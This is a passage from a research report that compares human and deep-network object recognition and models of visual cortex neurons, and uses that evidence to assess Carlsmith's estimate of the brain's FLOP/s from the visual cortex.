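People's fastest responses when classifying pictures take 150 to 200 milliseconds, according to the review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* The formula requires the rate at which people can take in pictures, which may be higher than this time suggests because a new picture can enter V1 while the previous one is still passing through later areas.

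The best evidence on rate comes from experiments that show pictures in a rapid stream. *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* summarises early work in which Potter and Levy showed people 16 photographs at rates from one every two seconds to eight a second. They concluded that the visual system works on each picture for just as long as it stays in view. Potter later described a scene to people and asked them to spot it in a stream with no gaps. They did better than chance even at 113 milliseconds a picture. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* describes this study and also reports that Hagmann and Potter found above-chance performance at under 80 milliseconds a picture when people learned the target only after the stream had ended.

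Other experiments flash one picture at a time. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* reports accuracy for eight observers who had to choose among eight categories. The table puts these results beside the streams and converts each exposure into a rate:

| Task | Time per picture | Pictures per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a target in a stream | 13 ms | 77 | possible |
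| Choose among eight categories | 17 ms | 59 | 40% correct; chance is 12.5% |
| Detect a target named after a stream of six | under 80 ms | over 12 | better than chance |
| Detect a scene described beforehand | 113 ms | 9 | better than chance |
| Choose among eight categories | 267 ms | 4 | 94.65% correct |
| Choose five of 1,000 ImageNet categories | about 60 s | 0.02 | 94.9% correct |

The 13-millisecond figure comes from *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, which also notes that people do better when each picture is shown for longer.

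None of the experiments directly measures the share of pictures that people can name correctly in a continuous stream, which is needed to estimate r. Spotting one target among many pictures is easier than naming them all, and people can score better than chance while still making many mistakes. When a single picture is flashed, the visual system may keep processing it after it has gone. Certainly nobody could keep naming objects at 59 pictures a second.

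Ten pictures a second is a reasonable estimate of how fast people can extract something useful from each one. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) tested people online at exposures from 25 to 2,000 milliseconds, on a task with a chance score of about 14 percent, and found that they already did fairly well at 100 milliseconds. But people remember few of the pictures they see at that rate. *Briefly Flashed Scenes Can Be Stored in Long-Term Memory* describes an experiment in which people saw pictures for 110 milliseconds each. They later recognised 92.5 percent of them when a new picture started every 1.5 seconds, but only 25 percent when the pictures came in quick succession.

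For accuracy near people's best, about four pictures a second fits the data better, and it is within the range of two to five given by ordinary eye movements. Harder pictures take longer. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) showed people objects for 40 or 150 milliseconds and then again with no time limit. With no limit, people found the task very easy but took 2.0 seconds on average to answer. But the rate could be higher, because brain recordings suggest that people can categorise two pictures at once with little loss, as *Attention in natural scenes* notes, although performance falls with more than two.

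People trade speed for accuracy, so a value of r means little without the accuracy that goes with it. *SATBench* (2022) measured this trade-off by having 148 observers answer when they heard a beep, which came at a fixed delay after the picture. Their accuracy rose with the delay. The study compared them with networks that can stop early with a provisional answer, using FLOPs as the equivalent of reaction time, and some of these networks produced curves much like people's. A good way to estimate r × N would be to choose one accuracy, find the human time and the network's FLOPs at that accuracy, and divide the FLOPs by the time. *SATBench* compares the shapes of the curves instead, but its data are closer to what the formula requires than any others discussed here.

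*Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (2020), a related study, reports human efficiency as 0.6 percent of a network's on small pictures from ten categories with random noise added. Efficiency here means how well an observer copes with noise. It is unrelated to FLOPs, so the figure cannot be used in place of R.

### Distorted pictures at a glance

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) made the comparison fairer to both people and networks. People saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise mask for another 200 to limit feedback in the brain. They then clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or truck. A network's score for each of the 16 was the sum of its scores for the ImageNet categories that belong to it, so the task did not require telling dog breeds apart.

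In an experiment with twelve kinds of image distortion and 82,880 trials, people were more accurate than ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on nearly everything except changes of colour. Their lead was small at low contrast and larger under noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

Training on distorted pictures solved the problem only for the distortions used in training. A ResNet-50 trained on one type of noise recognized pictures with that noise better than people did. But after training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, it performed at chance on pictures with uniform noise, although people can barely tell the two types of noise apart.

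Three years later the picture had changed. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, again at 200 milliseconds with a mask. These are some of the networks' average scores, with one later entry from the public leaderboard of *modelvshuman*, the software that the group released:

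| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy on the 17 sets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M) | 14 million | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ResNet-152, four times as wide (BiT-M) | 14 million | 68.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-22B, later entry | 4 billion | 83.7% |

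ViT-L, trained on 14 million pictures, did better than people on average, and CLIP, trained on pictures paired with text from the web, came close to human performance. Networks did better than people on 12 of the 17 test sets. People did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another.

The table also bears on Carlsmith's middle value for k, which rests on BiT-L's better handling of unfamiliar pictures. Most of the improvement seems to come from training data. Training on more pictures raised the plain ResNet-50's score by almost 12 points with no change in its arithmetic. Replacing that network with the giant ResNet-152, which has the same design as BiT-L, multiplies the arithmetic by more than 40 and adds only 1 to 3 points. Size mattered more among transformers, where ViT-L beat the smaller ViT-B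 by 6 points on the same data. Still, much of the robustness that k is meant to cover may need no extra arithmetic at inference.

Training on pictures from the web may have made the distortions in these tests familiar to large networks. *LAION-C* argues that the older robustness tests no longer measure what they were meant to, since web pictures already contain blur and compression damage. A large network's score on them may therefore reflect familiarity with the distortions, like the 2018 networks' success on noise they had trained on. Geirhos and colleagues thought it unlikely that CLIP had seen many of their stranger distortions, though it had probably seen plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures. People also have years of experience with fog, rain and dirty windows before they take the test.

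People might also score higher with more time, since Geirhos and colleagues deliberately limited viewing to 200 milliseconds. Their result shows that networks match people who see an image briefly, but not whether they match people who look longer.

### Whether networks fail where people do

Two systems can have the same score and get different pictures wrong. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a person and a network are each right on 95 percent of pictures, they will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5 percent of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Error consistency is

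(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

CLIP scored 0.28 for agreement with people, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.17 for EfficientNet-L2, by far the most accurate of the 52 networks. People agreed with one another much more than these networks agreed with them. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have quite different designs, scored 0.74 for agreement with each other on sketches, but a ResNet-50 trained on a different dataset scored only 0.44 with the standard ResNet-50. This suggests that networks make the same mistakes largely because they train on the same pictures.

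In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same human data and sorted the distortions by how hard people found them. They measured difficulty as the drop in people's accuracy from its level for clean pictures (on a logarithmic odds scale), divided by the spread of the clean scores. The conditions fell into four groups, ranging from clean pictures to ones so distorted that people were only guessing, which makes comparisons in that last group pointless. Vision-language models made the most human-like errors overall. No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agree with each other, and people still often beat networks on heavily blurred pictures.

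Linsley and colleagues had volunteers in an online game mark the regions that helped them recognise an object, then compared these marks with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. Agreement was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which accounted for about half the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less, as they came to rely on features such as background texture. Training networks to attend to the same regions as people improved agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) similarly finds that, for silhouettes, a more accurate model does not always agree more often with the most common answer from ten observers.

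Convolutional networks have long been criticized for relying too much on texture. When a picture gives an object the outline of one thing and the surface of another, people mostly go by the outline, while ordinary convolutional networks lean towards the surface. The 2021 study found that vision transformers and adversarially trained networks were closer to people, but none of the 52 networks matched them.

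Adversarial training is a defence against adversarial images, which are altered very slightly to make a network fail but usually look normal to people. In the 2021 tests, the more strongly a ResNet-50 was trained against such attacks, the worse it coped with ordinary damage to images, and rotating pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50 percent. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that adversarial images which fool many networks also swayed people who saw them for well under a tenth of a second. No test gives a network and a person the same attack budget, so there is no network to cite as a match for people.

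Two further results are reasons for caution about claims of a gap between people and networks. In the original 2019 report on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places, networks' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points, but larger networks have since recovered much of that loss. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures they checked have the wrong label. Wrong labels are more common in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that networks get wrong, where *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates their share at about 36 percent.

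The choice of test images can also affect the comparison. Ullman and colleagues cropped pictures until most people could no longer recognise them. The last crop reduced people's accuracy by 71 percentage points and networks' by only 14, and the researchers concluded that people use features that networks lack. But they had chosen the crops for their effect on people. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a later experiment that used crops selected for their effect on a network. In that experiment, the network's accuracy dropped by a fairly large amount and people's by a small amount.

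A network that fails on different pictures from a person, but equally often, does the job equally well, so the difference in errors should count for little in R. It matters mainly as a warning that the network may do badly on the next test, as networks did on ImageNetV2 in 2020. Raising k until a network makes the same kinds of errors as a person therefore makes little sense, and larger networks do not reliably make those errors.

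### The values of k that the tests support

The table takes EfficientNet-B2's 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs as the baseline, so k is a network's FLOPs per picture divided by that number.

| Test | Smallest network known to match people | FLOPs per picture | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses, one annotator | EfficientNet-B2 | 2 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| ImageNet, any correct label, average of five people | CoAtNet-2 (estimate) | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | about 15 |
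| 17 altered sets, 200 ms | ViT-L; CLIP ViT-B/32 comes close | 1.2 × 10¹¹; 9 × 10⁹ | about 60; about 4 |
| ImageNetV2, any correct label | none among those tested in 2020 | – | unknown |
| ObjectNet | no comparable human score | – | unknown |
| Shape over texture | none among the 52 tested in 2021 | – | unknown |
| Errors on the same pictures as people | none | – | unknown |
| Adversarial images | none | – | unknown |

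CoAtNet-2's estimated accuracy is 96.0 percent, compared with a human average of 95.2 percent. The estimate is rough because it was made by adding 8.9 points, the median adjustment for networks from 2012 to 2018, to the network's top-1 accuracy of 87.1 percent. The transformer figures are calculated from the formula for a transformer block. CLIP needs little computation because its patches are 32 pixels wide, which leaves only 50 tokens to process.

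Each value of k is an upper limit for its test, since a smaller network might do as well. EfficientNet-B1, which uses 1.4 × 10⁹ FLOPs, beats B2's published top-1 accuracy when trained on extra pictures, so k in the first row could be about 0.7. Researchers report the most accurate network on the 17 altered sets, and nobody has looked for the smallest one that matches people.

For naming objects, the evidence therefore supports a k of 1 to 60, with a middle range of roughly 4 to 15. Carlsmith's 100 is possible but untested, and his 1,000 would have to account for abilities that none of these experiments measures. The altered-pictures row also needs its own r. At 200 milliseconds per picture, people process no more than five a second, so combining that row's k with an r of ten would count the network's computation twice.

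### What single-image tests leave out

Kate Storrs, a vision scientist, told Carlsmith in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020) that naming the main object in an image is a tiny part of what the visual system does. People see a three-dimensional space they can move through, full of objects with positions, materials and possible uses. Storrs guessed that naming builds on such a description, and that a network doing all of it would have to be more powerful than one that only names objects. She also thought the richness of human vision is partly an illusion, since we don't see sharply or in colour at the edge of the visual field.

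Even for naming, the number of categories is hard to estimate. Storrs pointed out that a person who has seen tens of thousands of chairs recognises each as a chair and also sees at once how it differs from the others. As a very rough estimate, she suggested counting common nouns and allowing 100 or 1,000 recognisable examples of each. The 17 altered sets use 16 categories.

Some researchers have begun to test other abilities. *The 3D-PC* (2024) tests how well people and machines can take another viewpoint on a scene. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares descriptions written by people with those written by vision-language models spanning a decade. The older models matched the weakest human descriptions on standard photographs but fell well below them on scenes of complex social behaviour. Describing those scenes depends as much on understanding people as on seeing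 them, so a match would be little evidence about the visual cortex alone.

These experiments leave out motion and action almost entirely. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition* notes that networks built for still pictures have trouble accounting for recognition in a changing scene. The experiments on speed use streams of unrelated photographs, so they don't test how people or networks follow a moving object such as a ball. No study here compares a person and a network at guiding a hand or walking round an obstacle under equal conditions.

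The other large omission from these comparisons is learning. Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2018 that networks usually need orders of magnitude more training data than people. For the ImageNet contest, GoogLeNet trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures, while the annotator who beat it had practised on 500. The annotator could also look at 13 examples of each category and had already seen most of the objects over a lifetime.

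## What recordings from visual neurons show

The only physiological evidence on f, the part of a brain region's work that goes to recognising objects, comes from recordings in particular visual areas. We can learn little about f from tests on people, because a person's answer comes from the whole brain. In the recording studies, researchers compare activity inside a network with the activity of neurons in V1, V4 or IT in response to the same pictures. A close match might mean the network and the area do the same job.

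### How researchers test a network against neurons

A macaque keeps its eyes on a spot while hundreds or thousands of pictures appear, and electrodes record the spikes of nearby neurons. Researchers then run the same pictures through the network and save the output of every unit in one layer. For each neuron, they fit a linear map, a weighted sum of the units' outputs that matches the neuron's response as closely as possible. They fit the weights on most of the pictures and test the predictions on the rest. They usually repeat this for every layer and report the one that predicts best.

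The usual score is the share of explainable variance, which Batty and colleagues also used for the retina:

share explained = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

The noise variance is how much a neuron's responses vary across repeats of the same picture. Suppose a neuron's total variance is 10 and its noise variance is 6. A perfect model still has an error of 6 and scores 1, while a model that always predicts the neuron's average response has an error of 10 and scores 0. An error of 8 scores 0.5. Some groups instead report a correlation, which is not directly comparable with this score because a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half the variance.

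### About half the variance in IT, V4 and V1

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, showed monkeys 5,760 pictures of computer-rendered objects from eight categories. The objects varied in size, position and angle, and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. The group recorded from 168 sites in IT and tested thousands of small convolutional networks on the same pictures. Networks that sorted the objects into categories more accurately also predicted the IT responses better. Among the networks the group had tuned for sorting, the correlation between sorting accuracy and how well they predicted IT responses was 0.78.

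They then searched for a stronger network, using different objects and backgrounds, and found one with four layers. Its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its middle layers predicted about half of the variance in V4. They used no neural data to choose the network. A hypothetical model given the correct category of every object predicted IT much less well than the network did, so IT responses contain a lot of information besides the category.

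In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) used deep networks to predict how V1 neurons respond to pictures. They showed two macaques 1,450 greyscale photographs and four artificial textures made from each, for 60 milliseconds per picture with no gaps. The fifth of the 16 convolutional layers of VGG-19, a classifier trained on ImageNet, gave the best predictions, accounting for 51.6 percent of the explainable variance in the neurons' responses.

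That figure covers only 166 of the 307 neurons that Cadena and colleagues recorded. They excluded 45 because the recording sessions had too few repeats to measure noise. They dropped another 96 because the picture accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance in their responses, which left 63 percent of the neurons they could assess. In those 166, the picture accounted for 28.5 percent of the total variance on average, so the network explained about 15 percent of all the variation in their spike counts (0.516 × 0.285).

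Much of the rest may be chance. The neurons fired about 21 times per second while the pictures were showing, or 1.3 spikes in the 60 milliseconds counted for each picture. With counts that low, random variation can easily be larger than the effect of the picture, even in a neuron that responds only to pictures. The rate of 21 spikes per second is more than 100 times Lennie's estimate of the average for the cortex, partly because the pictures covered exactly the patch of the visual field that these cells respond to.

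Cadena and colleagues also fitted simpler models to the same neurons. The table adds the arithmetic that each one needs for a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, worked out from the published layer sizes:

| Model of V1 | MACs per patch | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron | 1.6 × 10³ | 16.3% |
| Gabor filters, a standard bank of edge detectors | 5.5 × 10⁵ | 45.6% |
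| Three-layer network trained only on the recordings | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 49.8% |
| First five layers of VGG-19 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 51.6% |

The neurons share the arithmetic in the last three rows, apart from a final weighted sum for each neuron.

Cadena and colleagues concluded that V1 needs at least four nonlinear processing steps, but Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues needed fewer in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025). They fitted new networks to the same 166 neurons and explained 56 percent of the variance with two convolutional layers. Adding two more layers did not help. They attribute most of the gain over an earlier shallow design to letting each neuron draw on a larger area of the image. They also recorded 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 and kept the 14,504 that responded reliably, for which two layers explained 71 percent of the variance and four layers 73 percent. The first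 layer needed only 16 filters. When they fitted a separate model to each neuron, the second layer needed an average of 32 filters for mice and 7 for monkeys.

### Larger and more accurate networks

For several years, better classifiers were also better models of the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which suggested that engineers would eventually produce an accurate model of the visual cortex just by improving their classifiers. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* by training more than 600 networks. They varied the size and design of the network and trained on anything from one picture per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a set of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories.

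They scored each network against recordings from 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2, 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. They also scored behavioural alignment, which measures how closely a network's confusions between objects match those of primates on 240 pictures. Both scores are correlations, scaled so that 1 is the best possible. With C as the training compute divided by 10¹³ FLOPs, the curves that fitted best were:

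- neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16
- behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

Increasing training compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs raises neural alignment from 0.39 to 0.44 and behavioural alignment from 0.30 to 0.47. On this curve, neural alignment can never pass 0.48. Behavioural alignment keeps rising slowly and would reach 0.8 at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, but Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curve may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

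Adding training data helped more than enlarging the networks. For the best brain alignment, Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the number of training samples should grow as compute to the power 0.7 and the number of weights as compute to the power 0.3. Scaling up improved the match to behaviour most, followed by IT and V4, and hardly improved the match to V2 and V1. Convolutional networks matched the recordings fairly well even before training, while transformers needed a lot of data to catch up. Training without labels led to the same plateau.

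Linsley and colleagues found that networks' predictions of responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT) improved until the networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, then declined instead of leveling off. These results came from Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that scores models against neural recordings. The best networks at that accuracy explained about half of the variance. The group saw the same decline when it tested hundreds of networks from a standard library on recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes. EVA-02, which is more accurate than people on ImageNet, predicted IT about as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 network for phones that needs a tiny fraction of the arithmetic.

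The two studies used different networks. Gokce and Schrimpf trained theirs under controlled conditions on one or two million pictures, while many of the networks in Linsley and colleagues' comparison had learned from huge collections of web images. The decline may therefore come from what the networks learned rather than from their size. Linsley and colleagues checked whether size, depth, design or training data explained the differences among the more accurate networks, and none of them did. Networks that they trained to rely on the same parts of a picture as people predicted IT better.

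The evidence on IT is also narrower than the number of studies suggests, because Brain-Score uses the same recordings as Yamins and colleagues. A decade of IT scores therefore depends heavily on 168 recording sites and one style of artificial picture.

These results mean that we can't use neural data to choose the network for N in the efficiency ratio R. Quite different networks get similar scores, so we can't look for the size at which the match to the brain becomes good enough. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, a study of human visual areas, found that every design it tested did equally well once trained and fitted.

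### Compact models of V4

A network that predicts an area's responses can be far larger than that task requires. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023), in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, measured this excess in V4. They recorded about 50 neurons in each of 44 sessions with three macaques, using about 78,000 different pictures in all. A linear map from the classifier ResNet-50 explained 45 percent of the explainable variance in the typical neuron. Replacing the linear map with a set of small networks that took ResNet-50's outputs as input, and averaging their predictions, raised this to 60 percent, but the whole model had 60 million parameters.

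The researchers shrank the large model by distillation and pruning. For each neuron, they trained a five-layer network on the large model's predictions for 12 million pictures, then pruned its filters until accuracy had dropped by 5 percent. The compact models typically had 164 filters and explained 55 percent of the variance, with about 5,000 times fewer parameters than the large model and 500 times fewer than ResNet-50. The researchers needed the large model because the small network scored only 11 percent when trained directly on the recordings.

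In a harder test than predicting responses to ordinary photographs, Cowley and colleagues used the compact models to design pictures that should excite particular neurons, then showed these to the monkeys in later sessions. The neurons responded about 2.5 times as strongly to these pictures as to random photographs. The version published in *Nature*, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), reports that models of V1 and IT can also be compressed strongly.

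Compact models save proportionally less arithmetic than parameters, because a convolutional filter uses each weight at many positions. A compact model of one neuron has about 12,000 weights. Its input is a picture 112 pixels wide, and it halves the grid's width and height twice, so each weight is used at between 784 and 12,544 positions. That gives 2 × 10⁷ to 3 × 10⁸ FLOPs per picture. Between 7 and 100 of these models would need as much arithmetic as one forward pass of EfficientNet-B2, and V4 has many millions of neurons.

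Running a separate model for each neuron would therefore waste a lot of computation. Cowley and colleagues also tried a single model in which all the neurons shared the first three layers. With 10 filters in each shared layer, it beat the linear map from ResNet-50, and it hardly improved beyond about 50 filters per layer. As with the networks fitted to the retina, when layers are shared, the computation per cell depends mostly on how many cells share them.

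These figures are also much lower than the highest estimate for a single neuron. At ten pictures per second, a compact model uses 2 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, a hundredth to a seventh of what Beniaguev and colleagues' network needs to copy one cortical neuron. The compact model also does all the processing between the picture and V4, while Beniaguev's network starts from the signals that reach the neuron's synapses. But the compact model has an easier target, the average number of spikes in a tenth of a second, and it still misses 45 percent of the explainable variance. Nobody knows how much more computation it would take to predict the rest.

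### Networks that never learned to name objects

Networks that were not trained to recognise objects can also predict the responses of visual neurons, which weakens the evidence that these neurons work on recognition. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) describes one such network, which has 11 layers and was trained one layer at a time, without labels or any task. Each layer applies a fixed set of edge-like filters, then uses principal component analysis to keep only the combinations of filter outputs that vary most from one picture to the next.

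The group compared the network with functional MRI scans of eight people who had each looked at about 10,000 photographs. These scans measure blood flow in small blocks of tissue, so each measurement averages over many neurons. After training on only 1,000 pictures without labels, the network predicted responses in the higher ventral stream much better than an untrained copy did. Adding some training with labels improved its later layers further, and the combination did better than ordinary training on the same 1,000 pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the two methods did about equally well.

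Passi and colleagues also showed people groups of pictures that a unit in the last layer responded to strongly or weakly, and asked them to match the groups. People were right 87 percent of the time for the network built without labels, 68 percent for the untrained one and 96 percent for a network trained on all of ImageNet. Summarising how natural images vary is therefore enough to produce many of the features that people notice and the visual cortex responds to.

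The evidence from mice goes further, though mouse vision may work differently. In *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale*, Conwell, Mayo and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of 91 network designs. For 17 designs, the untrained version, which had random weights, predicted the responses of single neurons at least as well as the trained version. Most of the 17 were convolutional, so part of their success probably comes from applying the same filters everywhere in the picture. Trained networks still predicted single neurons better on average, and they were always better at matching which pictures produce similar responses across a whole population of neurons. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, networks with only four convolutional layers predicted the responses of mouse neurons as well as much deeper networks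 did.

The task a network learns seems to matter more in higher areas. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks of the same design trained on many different visual tasks. The networks predicted V1 better than V4 overall, and those trained on tasks that involve the meaning of a picture predicted V4 best. If the task does matter more in higher areas, f is probably higher in V4 and IT than in V1, and a single value for the whole visual cortex hides that difference.

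### What else the visual areas do

Kording told Open Philanthropy that the traditional view, in which each brain area has one simple job such as finding edges, was dying out. He said that when researchers look for a signal that matters to an animal, they find it nearly everywhere. V1, for example, carries signals about movement and expectations. He also said that rewards explain more of the activity in the primary motor cortex than movement does.

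Most of the direct evidence comes from mice. In 2018 Saleem and colleagues had mice run through a virtual corridor with two identical-looking stretches. Many V1 neurons responded much more strongly in one stretch than in the other, so their activity depended on where the mouse was as well as on what it saw. In 2019 Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex and found that much of their activity followed the animal's behaviour, such as movements of its face, even in the dark. Du and colleagues note that these behavioural signals seem to be absent from primate V1, so the mouse results are weak evidence about f in people.

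Other functions do appear in primates. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, but people see no hole there because the brain fills in the gap from the surroundings. Komatsu and colleagues reported in 2000 that some neurons in macaque V1 respond when a large surface covers the blind spot, although the eye sends no signal from there. Prediction may be another function. In 1999 Rao and Ballard proposed that higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, which send back only the errors. Their model reproduced the way many V1 neurons respond less to a line that extends beyond their receptive field.

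The visual areas also supply information for actions. Kording gives the example of a water bottle, which a person must be able to grasp and hold as well as name. He thinks the only way to find out everything the rest of the brain needs from vision is to build a system that learns all of it. Cadena and colleagues likewise write that V1 clearly serves many tasks besides naming objects.

Standard experiments leave out much of what visual neurons do. The monkeys keep their eyes still while looking at still pictures, and they have nothing to reach for. Cadena and colleagues point out that flashing pictures for 60 milliseconds mostly captures the first wave of activity, before feedback from higher areas arrives. Researchers also average responses over repeated presentations, which treats changes due to learning as noise. Some exclude neurons that respond to more than the picture. Conwell and colleagues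 kept 6,619 of about 59,610 mouse neurons, partly by excluding those whose responses changed with the animal's running speed.

### From explained variance to a share of the work

These scores are not a reliable measure of f. A network trained on recognition could explain half the variance in V1 even if less than half of V1's computation is for recognition. Kording points out that some variance is very easy to explain. Simple models account for about 30 percent of the variance in V1, he said, but one can explain half the variance in the activity of a computer's transistors just by knowing that it is switched off at night.

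The models of V1 support his objection. A bank of edge detectors explains 45 percent of the variance, and the first five layers of VGG-19 explain only 51 percent with more than 300 times as much arithmetic. The amount of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it took. The same may be true of the unexplained half, which could come from a simple adjustment that every neuron makes, such as scaling its response to the overall contrast, or from a large amount of processing that nobody has identified.

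The score also depends on the fitting method. Cowley and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 outputs as input to both of their large models of V4, but the more flexible map raised the share explained from 45 to 60 percent. If f were equal to that share, the change in statistical method would raise the estimate of V4's work on recognition by a third. In Cadena and colleagues' study, removing the constraints on the 25,600 weights fitted to each neuron reduced the score from 52 to 33 percent.

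In V1, VGG-19 explains about half of the variance that comes from the picture but about 15 percent of the total variance. The total also includes variance from chance and from activity unrelated to the picture, and these experiments cannot separate the two. Including the neurons that Cadena and colleagues dropped would probably lower the 15 percent figure further.

Even a perfect score would show only that the network contains the features the neurons respond to. It would not show that the area's work goes to recognition, since networks trained on other tasks, or not trained at all, predict the same neurons. The evidence is strongest for IT. Yamins and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the recorded responses. Using IT activity, it recognized objects about as well as people do, even when the objects varied a lot in position and angle. Using V4 activity, it did not. A value of f close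 to zero is therefore implausible for IT. The recordings rule out very few values of f for V1.

Even perfect recordings would not settle the value of f, because several tasks use the same results. An edge that V1 detects can help a person name a cup, judge its distance and pick it up. Dividing the computation for that edge among the three tasks would make f small. Assigning all of it to recognition, because a brain that only named objects would still have to detect the edge, would make f larger and leave out only work that recognition doesn't need, such as tracking motion. The second method is closer to how the ratio counts a network's computation, since N includes all the computation in a classifier's early layers, even though those layers could also serve a network that estimates depth or finds objects.

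## Calculating the ratio, and how the choices move it

Calculating R requires a value for f, which the recordings do little to determine. Three writers have guessed values for vision in order to estimate the whole brain's FLOP/s. The same inputs give R once B comes from another source.

### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Carlsmith chose image classification because he was less confident about comparing networks with people at locating objects or writing captions. He started from EfficientNet-B2, which by his count needs 10⁹ FLOPs per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures per second. He then guessed what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much the network would have to grow to be fully human-level. Rearranging the formula for R, with R set to 1, gives the whole brain's FLOP/s:

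B = (N × r × k) / (s × f)

He worked this out for three combinations of guesses:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the visual cortex's capacity (f) | 10% | 1% | 0.3%, or 1% of V1 |
| Share of the whole brain's capacity (s × f) | 0.1–1% | 0.01–0.1% | 0.003–0.03% |
| Growth of the network (k) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Network's FLOP/s (N × r × k) | 10¹¹ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Whole brain's FLOP/s (B) | 10¹³–10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

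Each result is a range because he put the visual cortex at 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons.

Carlsmith had little evidence for f. He used 1 percent of V1 as the low end because Dario Amodei considered V1 a conservative choice, since a classifier plausibly does some of the work of later areas too. A smaller region makes the estimate for the brain larger, so choosing V1 guards against underestimating the brain. Carlsmith also tried to estimate f from the V1 recordings. The picture explained about 28 percent of the variance in about half of the neurons, and networks trained to recognise objects predicted about half of that. Multiplying the three figures gives 7 percent. Using 7 percent of V1 instead of 1 percent would lower his high estimate to between 5 × 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He didn't pursue this, and explained variance is a poor measure of f.

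He also argued that f, the share of the cortex's work that the networks also do, can't be tiny, because researchers can detect similarities between networks and visual neurons with brain scanners and electrodes.

A k of 10 allows for the eye's higher resolution. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, while a typical classifier takes about 150,000 input values, so matching the eye would take about seven times as many inputs. Carlsmith rounded this up to ten and assumed that FLOPs rise in proportion to the input. A k of 100 is his figure for the extra arithmetic in BiT-L, which copes better with unfamiliar pictures. A k of 1,000 adds an arbitrary factor of ten for improvements beyond BiT-L.

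Adding categories would hardly change k by itself. Carlsmith cites the psychologist Irving Biederman's estimate that people know 30,000 distinguishable kinds of object, which Biederman considered generous. EfficientNet-B2's last layer uses about 1,400 weights per category, so going from 1,000 categories to 30,000 would add about 4 × 10⁷ multiply-accumulates (MACs), or 4 percent of a forward pass. But telling that many categories apart reliably might take a larger network.

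The low and high estimates are far apart partly because Carlsmith paired a large f with a small k and a small f with a large k. The other pairings give estimates nearer the middle: 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with f at 10 percent and k at 1,000, and 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with f at 1 percent of V1 and k at 10. All these estimates should be twice as high, because his FLOP count for EfficientNet-B2 is a count of MACs.

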